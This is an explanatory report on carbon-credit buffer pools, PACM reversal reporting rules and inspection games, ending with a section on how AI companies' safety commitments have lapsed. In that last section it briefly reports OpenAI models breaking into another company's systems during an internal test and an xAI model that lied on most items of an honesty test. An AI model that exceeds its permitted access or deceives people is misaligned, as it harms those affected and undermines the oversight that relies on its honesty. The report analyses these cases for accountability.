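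Verra could answer the first criticism by publishing the data behind its rates. The UN's expert panel looked for explicit data and methods behind other crediting schemes' natural-risk figures and found none, according to the cover note to UNFCCC's draft risk tool. Interviews with people who designed California's pool suggested that its rates were educated guesses.

ACR, the registry that handled Klamath East, has gone further. In 2023 it proposed replacing the method in its *Tool for Reversal Risk Analysis and Buffer Pool Contribution Determination* (2016) with one that uses public maps of fire, flood, insects and disease, so that owners in riskier places contribute more. It published a second version of the tool in November 2024. Basing contributions on location addresses one of the main criticisms, though maps of past fires will still understate the risk if they leave out future warming.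 The tool applies to ACR's own pool, and projects in California's programme follow the state's rates even when ACR is their registry.

### The UN's default values

PACM is the first large market to propose rates based on this research. Its draft tool of June 2026 uses a worldwide extension of the method in Wu and colleagues. Cullenward, who co-wrote the study and sits on the panel, describes the connection in the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*. The study therefore had an advocate on the panel, but the panel published the method and data, so critics can check them.

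The calculation divides the world's forests into squares of 8 by 8 kilometres. For each square, it estimates

- how much carbon the trees and their roots hold;
- how often fires and other disturbances have cleared whole stands of trees, according to satellite records;
- how much carbon such a disturbance releases, with separate figures for tropical forests and for cooler ones;
- how a warmer climate would change both the growth of the forest and the disturbances.

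The tool then averages the squares in each province, country or region, giving more weight to squares with more carbon. The researchers ran nine disturbance scenarios and two climate scenarios. The panel chose a central disturbance scenario and the milder climate scenario, after finding that the two climate scenarios gave similar results.

The resulting rates are far higher than those in existing schemes. The draft figure for natural losses in Latin America is 32 percent, while Verra's projects against deforestation contributed an average of 2 percent. The two figures cover different forests, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

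One of three choices the panel left open in June was how to estimate losses that people cause. According to UNFCCC's slides from the meeting, the panel considered setting this risk at zero for cookstove projects, on the grounds that the model of household wood use already includes it. The alternative was to rely on expert judgement. The draft published after the meeting adopted neither option and included a request for figures from the public.

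The draft also adds natural and human risks together, which can count the same tree twice. Suppose nature alone would destroy 32 percent of a forest's carbon and people alone would destroy 20 percent. If the two risks are independent, adding them counts 6.4 percent of the carbon twice, so the total loss is 45.6 percent instead of 52. The panel suggested that addition might be reasonable if the risks are independent, but even then it would overstate the loss somewhat. The overlap would be larger if people tend to clear the forests that are likely to burn.

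The panel also considered whether to exclude projects above a maximum risk rating. It proposed no maximum for cookstoves and left the question open for forests.

The Supervisory Body then questioned whether cookstoves needed such rules. UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) records that in July the Body returned the draft method for household stoves and asked the panel to set out the benefits and drawbacks of considering reversal risk for these projects. The panel responded in September with an analysis and a second draft of the risk tool, both listed in UNFCCC's *Meetings of the Methodological Expert Panel*. The Supervisory Body approved two cookstove methods the following month. Forestry rates matter more to the pool's solvency, and the panel's procedures require a separate public consultation on them.

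### Underpriced risk and shared risk

A buffer pool can be too small because its members contribute too little to cover the average loss, which a higher contribution rate would fix, or because many members lose carbon at the same time.

California's rates are clearly too low for the average loss. They ignore drought and warming, vary little with location, and apply only to credits, although the losses come from all the trees. Climate change is only part of the explanation. Even without further warming, Wu and colleagues expect insects to cause a reversal across 23 percent of the area they studied, while owners contribute 3 percent of their credits for insects and disease together. Those percentages measure different things, since a reversal may take only a tenth of the carbon, but they give no reason to think the rates were generous even before further warming.

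California collects 8 to 10 percent of a project's credits for natural risks, and correcting that rate by a factor of 6.3 would raise it to 50 to 63 percent. Many owners in Idaho would probably not enrol, while a rate based on location could leave an owner in Ohio contributing less than the average. Anderegg favours steering new projects toward such low-risk areas. This would reduce both the losses and the shortage, but fewer forests would qualify for cover at a manageable rate.

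The evidence that losses arrive together is suggestive but weaker. About four-fifths of the fire losses that Badgley and colleagues estimated came from the 2020 and 2021 seasons, all in the western states, as we would expect if hot, dry years expose many forests at once. But half of the losses in the later count came from Colville alone, and a single very large project can drain a pool even if its losses are unrelated to those of other projects. Ten years of records are too few to separate the two effects. The factor of 6.3 does not separate them either, because it concerns the expected loss over a century and not how much of that loss arrives together.

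Warming creates a shared risk even if no two forests ever burn in the same year. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a mild one in which forests lose 20 percent of their credited carbon and a harsh one in which they lose 60 percent. The average loss is 40 percent, so a scheme that holds 40 percent of credits in reserve has set the correct rate on average. In the mild future, half of the reserve goes unused. In the harsh one, owners have sold 60 of every 100 credits but only 40 tonnes remain, so a third of the credits sold are no longer backed by stored carbon.

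If a scheme started with a low contribution rate and raised it once the harsh future seemed to be happening, the increase would apply only to new credits, because owners contribute when they receive credits. Contributions from new forests would then have to cover the losses of old ones.

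## How a loss is noticed, and what happens when nobody reports

A buffer pool covers only the losses that somebody records. In the scheme of 100 forests described earlier, buyers hold 84,000 credits and the pool holds 16,000. If ten forests burn, 90,000 tonnes remain in the trees. If only six of the ten owners report their fires, the registry cancels 6,000 credits instead of 10,000. It then lists 94,000 valid credits for 90,000 tonnes, and the pool still holds 4,000 credits that should have been cancelled.

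### What satellites and field plots can detect

Satellites are good at finding large, sudden losses. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, in enough detail to show patches 10 metres across. The images are free, so anyone can compare a forest before and after a fire or a clear-cut. Cloud can hide the ground for weeks, although radar satellites can image the ground through it.

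The amount of carbon lost is harder to judge from above. An image shows the treetops, so logging scattered large trees may leave few visible gaps. Soil can lose carbon without looking any different. Some scorched trees stay green for a season and die later.

Field crews measure carbon more directly. They record the species and trunk diameter of every tree in a small plot, then convert those figures to carbon with formulas derived from trees that researchers have cut down and weighed. But crews can visit only a sample of the forest. Suppose they measure 100 plots, and the carbon per plot has a standard deviation of half the average. The standard error is 50/√100, or 5 percent of the average, and the 90 percent confidence interval extends about 8 percent either side of the estimate. A loss of 5 percent could easily go unnoticed. Returning to the same plots reduces this problem because the crew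 measures the same trees twice.

Plots can also miss a clearing. If an owner clears 1 percent of a forest and a crew visits 50 random plots, the chance that every plot falls outside the clearing is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent. The crew therefore has about a 40 percent chance of finding the clearing. An owner who knows where the plots are can reduce that chance to zero by logging somewhere else. Satellite images would probably show the clearing if it were a single block, and the crew could then visit it.

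PACM leaves the choice of method to the rules for each type of project. For geological storage, the UNFCCC's standard lets operators who cannot easily measure the gas in the rock track the amount they inject instead. The estimate of how much gas remains stored then depends on a separate search for leaks.

### PACM's reporting sequence

PACM relies on the operator to raise the alarm. UNFCCC's detailed rules of October 2025 require the following reports.

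| Report | Deadline | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a possible reversal | 30 days after the operator learns of the event | No |
| Preliminary assessment | 90 days after the event ends | Only if it finds no reversal |
| Monitoring report on the loss | 365 days after the event ends | Yes |
| Annual statement | 31 March, covering the previous calendar year | Yes, but it can wait until the next monitoring report |
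| Regular monitoring report | Every one to five years, depending on the project type | Yes |

The rules are inconsistent about the first deadline. In the main text, the 30 days run from when the operator becomes aware of the event, while in a summary table they run from the event's end. The difference hardly matters for a week-long fire, but for a three-year beetle outbreak it determines whether the operator must give notice in the first summer or after the last one. The next two deadlines always run from the end of the event, so the first measurement of a slow loss may come from a regular monitoring report.

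A notice freezes the project's credits, so an operator with credits to sell has a reason to finish the assessment quickly. The operator would prefer to conclude that no reversal occurred, but that conclusion needs an auditor's verification and the Supervisory Body's approval. An operator who admits a reversal needs neither at this stage and goes straight to the full report, which is also required when the evidence is unclear.

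The full report must measure and classify the loss, map the damaged area, and review the project's risk rating. That review could raise the project's future contributions to the pool.

Operators of growing forests can be exempt from reporting small losses. If a forest is expected to gain 500 tonnes during a monitoring period and a storm releases 300, the rules for that project type may allow the operator not to notify anyone. The operator still has to measure the whole forest for the next monitoring report, which would show whether the expected growth had happened.

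The secretariat may also hear of a possible loss from an outsider, such as a journalist with satellite images. It then asks the operator either to file a notice or to explain within 30 days why none is needed. The secretariat must publish the operator's answer.

The annual statement covers years when nothing seems to have happened. An operator who reports no events has to give the basis for that conclusion. But because the audit can wait for the next monitoring report, a false statement could stand for up to five years.

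These deadlines were ready to be added to the market's operating rules by late 2025. A year later, the Supervisory Body approved new versions of those rules and the first version of the reversal risk tool, according to UNFCCC's *23rd meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026). An agenda paper for the meeting describes the revision as a way to incorporate the provisions on reversals.

### When a report does not arrive

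When an operator misses a deadline, the secretariat sends an automatic notice. The time limits below run from the date of that notice.

| Report | Penalty for lateness | Result if it is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | None | After 60 days, the event counts as a reversal and the operator must file a monitoring report |
| Annual statement | Credits frozen after 30 days | After 90 days, an avoidable reversal of every credit ever issued |
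| Monitoring report | Credits frozen immediately | After 180 days, an avoidable reversal of every credit ever issued |

If a report never comes, the rules presume that a reversal has happened. This is called a deemed reversal, and it covers every credit issued since the project began, including those that went to the buffer pool or the UN adaptation fund and those cancelled to benefit the climate.

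The forest operator in the earlier example received 677 of every 900 credits issued. After five identical periods, the registry has issued 4,500 credits and the operator has received 3,385. If the operator then fails to send an annual statement, the secretariat cancels 4,500 credits from the pool and the operator owes the pool 4,500, even if no trees have been lost. That is 1,115 more than the operator received.

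The rule is harsh because operators would otherwise often do better by staying silent. An operator who has cut down trees holding 600 tonnes of credited carbon owes 600 credits if it reports the loss and 4,500 if it doesn't. An operator whose forest has burned owes nothing if it reports the unavoidable loss, but also owes 4,500 if it doesn't. Only an operator who has cut down the whole forest owes the same either way.

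All this assumes that the operator can pay. The forest in the example contributed 800 credits to the pool, so the other 3,700 come from other projects. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the pool will probably never recover them. Failure to report on a healthy forest can therefore shrink the pool as much as a fire would. The climate is no worse off, since the trees are still there, but other projects have less protection against real losses.

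Deadlines are also harder for some operators to meet. *IETA, UNEP raise alarm over future of nature-based carbon removals* (Eco-Business, 2025) reports that Moriz Vohrer, an adviser to the UNFCCC on carbon removal, objected to a draft of the rules because villages and smallholders may have seasonal or logistical reasons for reporting late, or may need time to reach a consensus. The final rules give an automatic 90-day extension to operators who can't find an available auditor or who face circumstances beyond their control. Others can request more time if they provide evidence, and the secretariat publishes each request and the decision.

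Carbon Market Watch asked in 2024 for a final deadline for missing reports, and the limits of 90 and 180 days provide one. If an operator files its annual statement on 31 March and then disappears, the next statement is due a year later, and the presumption takes effect around the end of that June. An operator can therefore be completely silent for about 15 months at most before the presumption applies, unless it has obtained an extension.

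Verra allowed much more time under version 4 of its rules, which dates from 2019. If a forest project went five years without submitting a verified report, Verra put half of the project's pool credits on hold, because the carbon behind them might be gone. It put the rest on hold after ten years. Verra canceled pool credits equal to everything the project had been issued only after 15 years without a report, and only if the project was still in its crediting period. Both schemes eventually presume a total loss, but a buyer could have relied on an abandoned Verra project for more than a decade before Verra presumed one.

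### Five years after the Lionshead fire

In September 2020 the Lionshead fire burned the credited forest of the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs in central Oregon. California's rules required a verified estimate of the remaining carbon within 23 months of the loss's discovery, which would have put the deadline around August 2022.

*California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) reports that by September 2025, neither the project's owner nor the state regulator had disclosed the condition of the forest. CarbonPlan knew about the damage only from journalists.

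CarbonPlan had raised the matter more than two years earlier. The regulator and the registry, ACR, replied then that the project had reported the reversal properly, but that technical reasons had kept the information from becoming public. Badgley accepts that, on their account, the project met the letter of the law. He objects that the public was not told promptly and that the regulator had still not cancelled the pool credits.

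If the regulator and ACR are right, the owner did submit a report, and the delay came afterwards. The deemed-reversal rule would not have helped, because it applies only when no report arrives.

The delay made the pool look larger than it was. The regulator put the balance at 28.3 million credits, and Badgley calculated that subtracting the Lionshead losses would reduce that balance by roughly 10 percent. He also estimated that fires had by then used up almost 40 percent of the pool.

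PACM would have required a verified report in about half the time that California allows. Its secretariat has seven days to check that a report is complete and another 21 days to examine its substance. But the October 2025 rules set no deadline for it to cancel the pool credits. It must publish the serial numbers of cancelled credits, so readers could see that the scheme had dealt with a loss, but not that another was still waiting for a decision. A public list of every notice, with the date it arrived, would make a delay like the one after Lionshead much easier to see.

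### Monitoring after the last credit

Carbon can still escape after a project stops earning credits, so PACM requires operators to keep monitoring after the crediting period ends, with the same duties to report events and make up losses. The rules for each type of project set the minimum length of this later monitoring. An operator can hand the work to another organisation if the Supervisory Body and the host country agree.

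Reports can be simpler after crediting ends. If nothing has gone wrong, the project rules may let the operator show that the store holds at least as much carbon as it did then, without measuring the exact amount. But an operator with no new credits to sell has little reason to pay for this work except to avoid a debt.

The table shows the ways out, with their cost for the forest that has received 4,500 credits.

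| Way out | When it is available | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the risk is negligible | After the minimum monitoring period | The cost of gathering the evidence |
| Replace the credits | Any time after crediting ends | 4,500 credits |
| Transfer the duties to an insurer or guarantor | When the Supervisory Body approves the cover | A premium or fee |
| Deregister the project | On request | 3,700 credits, in addition to the 800 it gave the pool |

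An application based on negligible risk is open to public comment for 30 days. If the Supervisory Body rejects it, the operator must wait at least three years before applying again.

Replacement is simpler. The operator buys and cancels as many credits as the project has ever received, and after that a fire in the forest no longer affects the accounts. The replacement credits can come from any PACM project. If they come from another forest, the buyers' claims still depend on trees, which someone else monitors.

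An insurer or guarantor that takes over must have a plan for detecting future losses. Without one, it would collect a premium but seldom have to pay, because nobody would be watching for losses. The Supervisory Body has yet to settle how much cover is enough. Ecosystem Marketplace's *From crisis to compromise* describes the American Forest Foundation's proposal to fill this role with a Permanence Trust, an independent body that would monitor the stored carbon, assess the risks and make up any losses. It would suit owners who want to leave a project before the risk has ended, provided the trust lasted and had enough money.

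Deregistration costs the operator 800 fewer credits than a deemed reversal would. In theory, an operator who wants to leave should therefore ask to deregister rather than stop reporting, but one with no money can't afford either.

The fiercest dispute over the rules was about how long monitoring should last. The expert panel's July 2025 draft offered two options. Most of the panel's 16 members supported one that, as Vohrer describes it, required operators to show a risk of reversal below 5 percent over 100 years. One member supported the other, which required at least 45 years of monitoring after crediting.

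Vohrer called the 5 percent test "unrealistic for any land use project". He thought the alternative would also fail, because it implied a project life of at least 60 years, while most funding cycles last no more than 20 to 30. The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), an industry group, warned that the draft would exclude every land-based project from the market. Charlotte Streck of the advisory company Climate Focus described the first option as a barely hidden attempt to ban forest projects, at the expense of Indigenous peoples and poor countries.

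Carbon Market Watch preferred the first option. In *CMW input for a draft Article 6.4 standard on non-permanence and reversals* (2025), it called that option a good basis for the rules and argued that the second could not deal with reversals in a way that matched the science. The panel's co-chairs also defended long monitoring. Diagne and Fellermeyer (2025), in *Carbon Market Integrity*, pointed out that countries had already agreed that monitoring may stop only when someone has fully addressed the risk or shown that it is negligible. Operators who wanted to stop sooner could replace their credits while the panel looked for other solutions.

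Vohrer's point about funding is a good reason to hand the monitoring to someone else, but not to end it, because a forest's risk of loss does not fall when its investors leave. At a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, monitoring for 45 years would catch only about half of a group of forests' losses over a century. The industry has a strong argument about exclusion, since a forest project that cannot meet PACM's rules may sell its credits through a scheme with weaker ones.

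The Supervisory Body adopted neither number. UNFCCC's *Eighteenth meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2025) records that the duration must rest on "sound science for each individual methodology", meaning the rules for each project type. The Body also agreed to consider later whether to set a common monitoring period or risk threshold, and UNFCCC's *Workplan of the Supervisory Body 2026* proposes 2027 for that review. IETA welcomed the outcome as a significant improvement on the draft. Forest owners still do not know how long they would have to monitor, and the same argument could restart over the first forestry rules.

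### How much inspection is enough

The earlier case of a landowner tempted to log follows a general rule. Let G be the gain from breaking a promise, q the chance of detection and P the penalty. Keeping the promise pays when

q × P > G

If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 0.4, the penalty must be more than 10/0.4, or 25. This assumes the owner keeps the gain after being caught. If the regulator takes back the 10, a further fine of more than 15 is enough.

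The 50 random plots gave about a 0.4 chance of finding a clearing that covered 1 percent of the forest. To deter the owner, a regulator could pay for more plots or raise the penalty. Raising the penalty is usually cheaper, but it works only up to the amount the owner can pay. If the owner has assets of 20, a penalty of 25 deters no more than a penalty of 20, so the chance of detection has to be more than 0.5.

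PACM's largest penalty, the presumption of total loss, applies to missing reports, but the October 2025 rules do not extend it to false reports that arrive on time. The operator who has logged 600 tonnes would owe 4,500 credits for not reporting, but might owe only 600 if an auditor later caught a false statement. An operator could therefore risk less by lying than by not reporting, which makes the audits more important.

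The time between audits affects how long a loss goes unseen. If auditors come every T years and a fire is equally likely at any time, the average wait until the next audit is T/2, or two and a half years when audits are five years apart. Halving the wait means paying for twice as many audits.

Owners who know the audit schedule can go undetected for longer than average by starting to log the day after the auditor leaves, which gives them the full five years before the next visit. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the field in *Inspection Games* (2002), including how an inspector with limited resources should choose when to look.

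Suppose an audit takes place at the end of each five-year period and the inspector can afford one extra check in between. If the check always comes at the midpoint, an owner can log for two and a half years before anyone notices. An unannounced check can reduce that. Measure time as a fraction of the period, from 0 to 1. The inspector picks a random time x with probability density f(x), and the owner starts logging at time s. If the check comes after s, the logging goes unseen for x − s. If the check has already happened, it goes unseen until the end, for 1 − s. The average is

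V(s) = ∫ₛ¹ (x − s) f(x) dx + (1 − s) F(s)

where F(s) is the chance that the check came before s. The inspector wants V to be the same whenever the owner starts, so that no starting time is especially good. Setting the derivative to zero gives f(x) = 1/(1 − x). These probabilities add up to 1 when x runs from 0 to 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, so the check should fall somewhere in the first 63 percent of the period. The owner can then expect at most 1/e of the period, or 0.37, before discovery. Over five years that is about 1.8 years instead of 2.5.

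The advantage of a random date depends on the owner not knowing whether the check has happened. An owner who sees the inspector leave can start logging right away. If the period has length 1 and the check comes at time m on average, logging at the start gives an average of m before discovery, and waiting for the inspector to leave gives 1 − m. One of the two is always at least half the period, so a random date is then no better than a check at the midpoint. Buying a detailed satellite image on a secret date would preserve the advantage, but sending surveyors would not, because the owner would see them.

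It can still help to publish how often checks will happen. If every owner complies, inspections look wasteful and the inspector is tempted to cut them, which gives owners a reason to break the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir show that an inspector can do better by committing to a strategy in advance and announcing it. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 25, the inspector would commit to a chance of detection slightly above 0.4 but keep the dates and places secret.

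PACM's audits are less independent than this theory assumes. Operators hire their own auditors, and both sides know when the regular report is due. The second option in the 2025 draft would have used random checks on annual statements after crediting ended. According to Eco-Business, Carbon Market Watch objected that this was too little because verification should "happen frequently and consistently".

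Random checks can deter logging if the penalty is high enough. Suppose an auditor checks one statement in ten each year and always finds stumps from earlier logging. The chance of discovery over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, so a penalty of 25 would, on average, just outweigh a gain of 10 from logging. But an owner who logs anyway has a 59 percent chance of going unnoticed for those five years, during which the pool would replace none of the lost carbon. Carbon Market Watch's objection is therefore stronger on the accuracy of the accounts than on deterrence.

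Forest owners find it hard to hide felling, because stumps last for years. Unannounced inspection matters much more when a breach is brief and leaves no trace. If audits are scheduled every five years, someone can break a rule for a month between them without being caught. A single visit in a random month of the five years would catch that breach one time in 60, so the penalty would have to be more than 60 times the gain to deter it.

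## How AI safety commitments have lapsed

Outsiders can see when a forest owner has broken a promise by cutting down trees, but an AI company can break a safety commitment without any visible change. Most of what the public knows about lapsed commitments therefore comes from former employees, journalists and the companies' own announcements. Their accounts describe four kinds of lapse.

| Kind of lapse | What the company does | What outsiders can see |
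|---|---|---|
| Non-performance | Leaves the promise in place but does not carry it out | Usually nothing, unless an insider talks |
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the wording but adopts a reading under which it owes less | The new reading, if the company explains it |
| Open revision | Publishes a weaker promise | Both versions |
| Release through a condition | Relies on an exception that was part of the promise | The exception, but not always whether it applies |

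One case can involve several kinds of lapse. For example, a company may fail to do what it promised and then, when someone notices, claim that it had promised something else.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI stated its pledge of computing power twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It also called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

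Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised compute. The team got a much smaller amount from the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew reports that in 2026 the *New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

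OpenAI told US senators in a 2024 letter that its commitment was to give "AI safety" at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured, over several years and across the whole company, "not just to a specific team". It said it was still keeping the commitment.

The 2023 announcement left room for this argument because it gave neither the amount of compute OpenAI had secured nor a schedule for using it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows how much the schedule matters, assuming that OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in the first year and that its supply then doubled annually.

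| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the pledge would provide 15 times as much compute as the least generous. In this example OpenAI would use 1,500 units over the four years, so the two smallest readings are only 1.3 percent of its compute. Journalists also interpreted the pledge differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as 20 percent of the computing power secured by that day, while Tech Brew later called it a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

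The *New Yorker*'s figure does not prove a breach on the narrowest reading of the pledge. A share of 1 or 2 percent is consistent with the last row of the table for the first three years. The figure is also ambiguous, because 2 percent of a supply that had doubled would be 4 percent of the 2023 amount. If other teams' work counts and most of the compute can come at the end, nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the pledge until the four years end in July 2027. Even then, only OpenAI will have the records needed to add up the hours.

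The evidence about the team is much stronger. OpenAI disbanded its "chief basic research bet" after ten months, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to deliver most of the compute later. The letter to the senators also widened the purpose of the pledge to "AI safety", which could cover both the new work and OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safe. The 2023 announcement had described the new work as additional to those efforts.

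Widening the purpose could make the pledge much easier to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run them. If such monitoring counts, OpenAI could use it to meet much of a safety pledge, but carbon accountants would question whether it was additional, since OpenAI would have to do it anyway.

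The pledge to the Superalignment team therefore lapsed because OpenAI did not fulfill it, and OpenAI later reinterpreted what it had pledged. It is still unknown whether OpenAI will also fail to deliver the company-wide total.

### Narrow readings of safety rules

Most large AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds for models and list the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments to follow such frameworks. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three disputes over whether they kept that promise. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies.

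In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, but two outside analysts concluded that it was not. OpenAI also said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for.

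Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. That same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had done further checks and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

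The third company, xAI, had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week after publishing that limit, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher is a critic of the companies, and Google's claim of further checks may be true. But in all three cases the company decided what its rule meant when it already had a model to release. A forest owner also first judges whether a loss was avoidable, but under PACM an auditor and the Supervisory Body then review that judgement. No independent body could overrule the AI companies before their models went on sale.

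A numerical threshold did not prevent the dispute over xAI's model. A precise threshold makes a breach easier to see, but a company can still argue about which models the rule covers.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous capability. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

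Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
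- One company could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Competition was another reason. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that must stop when a test comes out badly has a reason to doubt the test, just as a forest owner who must pay for reported losses has a reason not to report them.

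In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps its existing safeguards and promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, as Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky had expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

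*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the history of an "escape clause" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its pledge was binding.

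Williams and Freund also argue that the public lost two benefits of the old pledge: releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more harm to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They nevertheless came to see the update more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought the public would learn more from the new reports.

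The change had no legal consequences. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. The detailed policy therefore remained voluntary, and the company could rewrite it at will.

Open revision is the easiest kind of lapse to detect. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six dated versions from September 2023 to April 2026, so anyone can see when the policy changed. The pause commitment lasted 29 months, while California's rules require a forest owner to protect stored carbon for 100 years.

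### Promises that depend on rivals

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence available by 3 June 2026.

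Of the four companies, the index gives more detail on Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes Anthropic's change from a unilateral pause to one that the company would consider depending on what its competitors did. For OpenAI, it cites an April 2025 framework under which the company may adjust its safeguards in response to rivals' releases. It states only briefly that Google DeepMind and Meta had voided or weakened earlier commitments, without comparing the old and new wording.

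Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns could have affected the grades, but they matter less for the claim about pledges, since anyone can check it by comparing the published documents. The claim is well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI but needs more evidence for the other two companies.

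OpenAI may use its exception to lower its safeguards only if doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI followed these terms, outsiders would know that it had used the exception, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased.

Other conditions are harder to see. In its public charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer, and to help it, if that developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as capable as a person. During Microsoft's 2019 investment, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive, discovered a term in the private contract that could release OpenAI from this promise by letting Microsoft block a merger with such a developer. Amodei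 recalls having to read the term aloud to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had denied that it existed. Altman does not remember this, according to the *New Yorker* passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

More recent calls for restraint have been conditional from the start. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have supported the option of slowing or pausing AI development. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these pauses would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on identical and verifiable terms. None of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until its rivals agree to act, a company cannot break such a promise, and the promise offers little protection.

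### Pauses that companies announced

Companies have also slowed development when no outsider could force them to. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

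OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards during the development of such models, so the pause at least partly fulfilled a commitment. The company also lost time and money by pausing, which is better evidence of good faith than another policy document would be.

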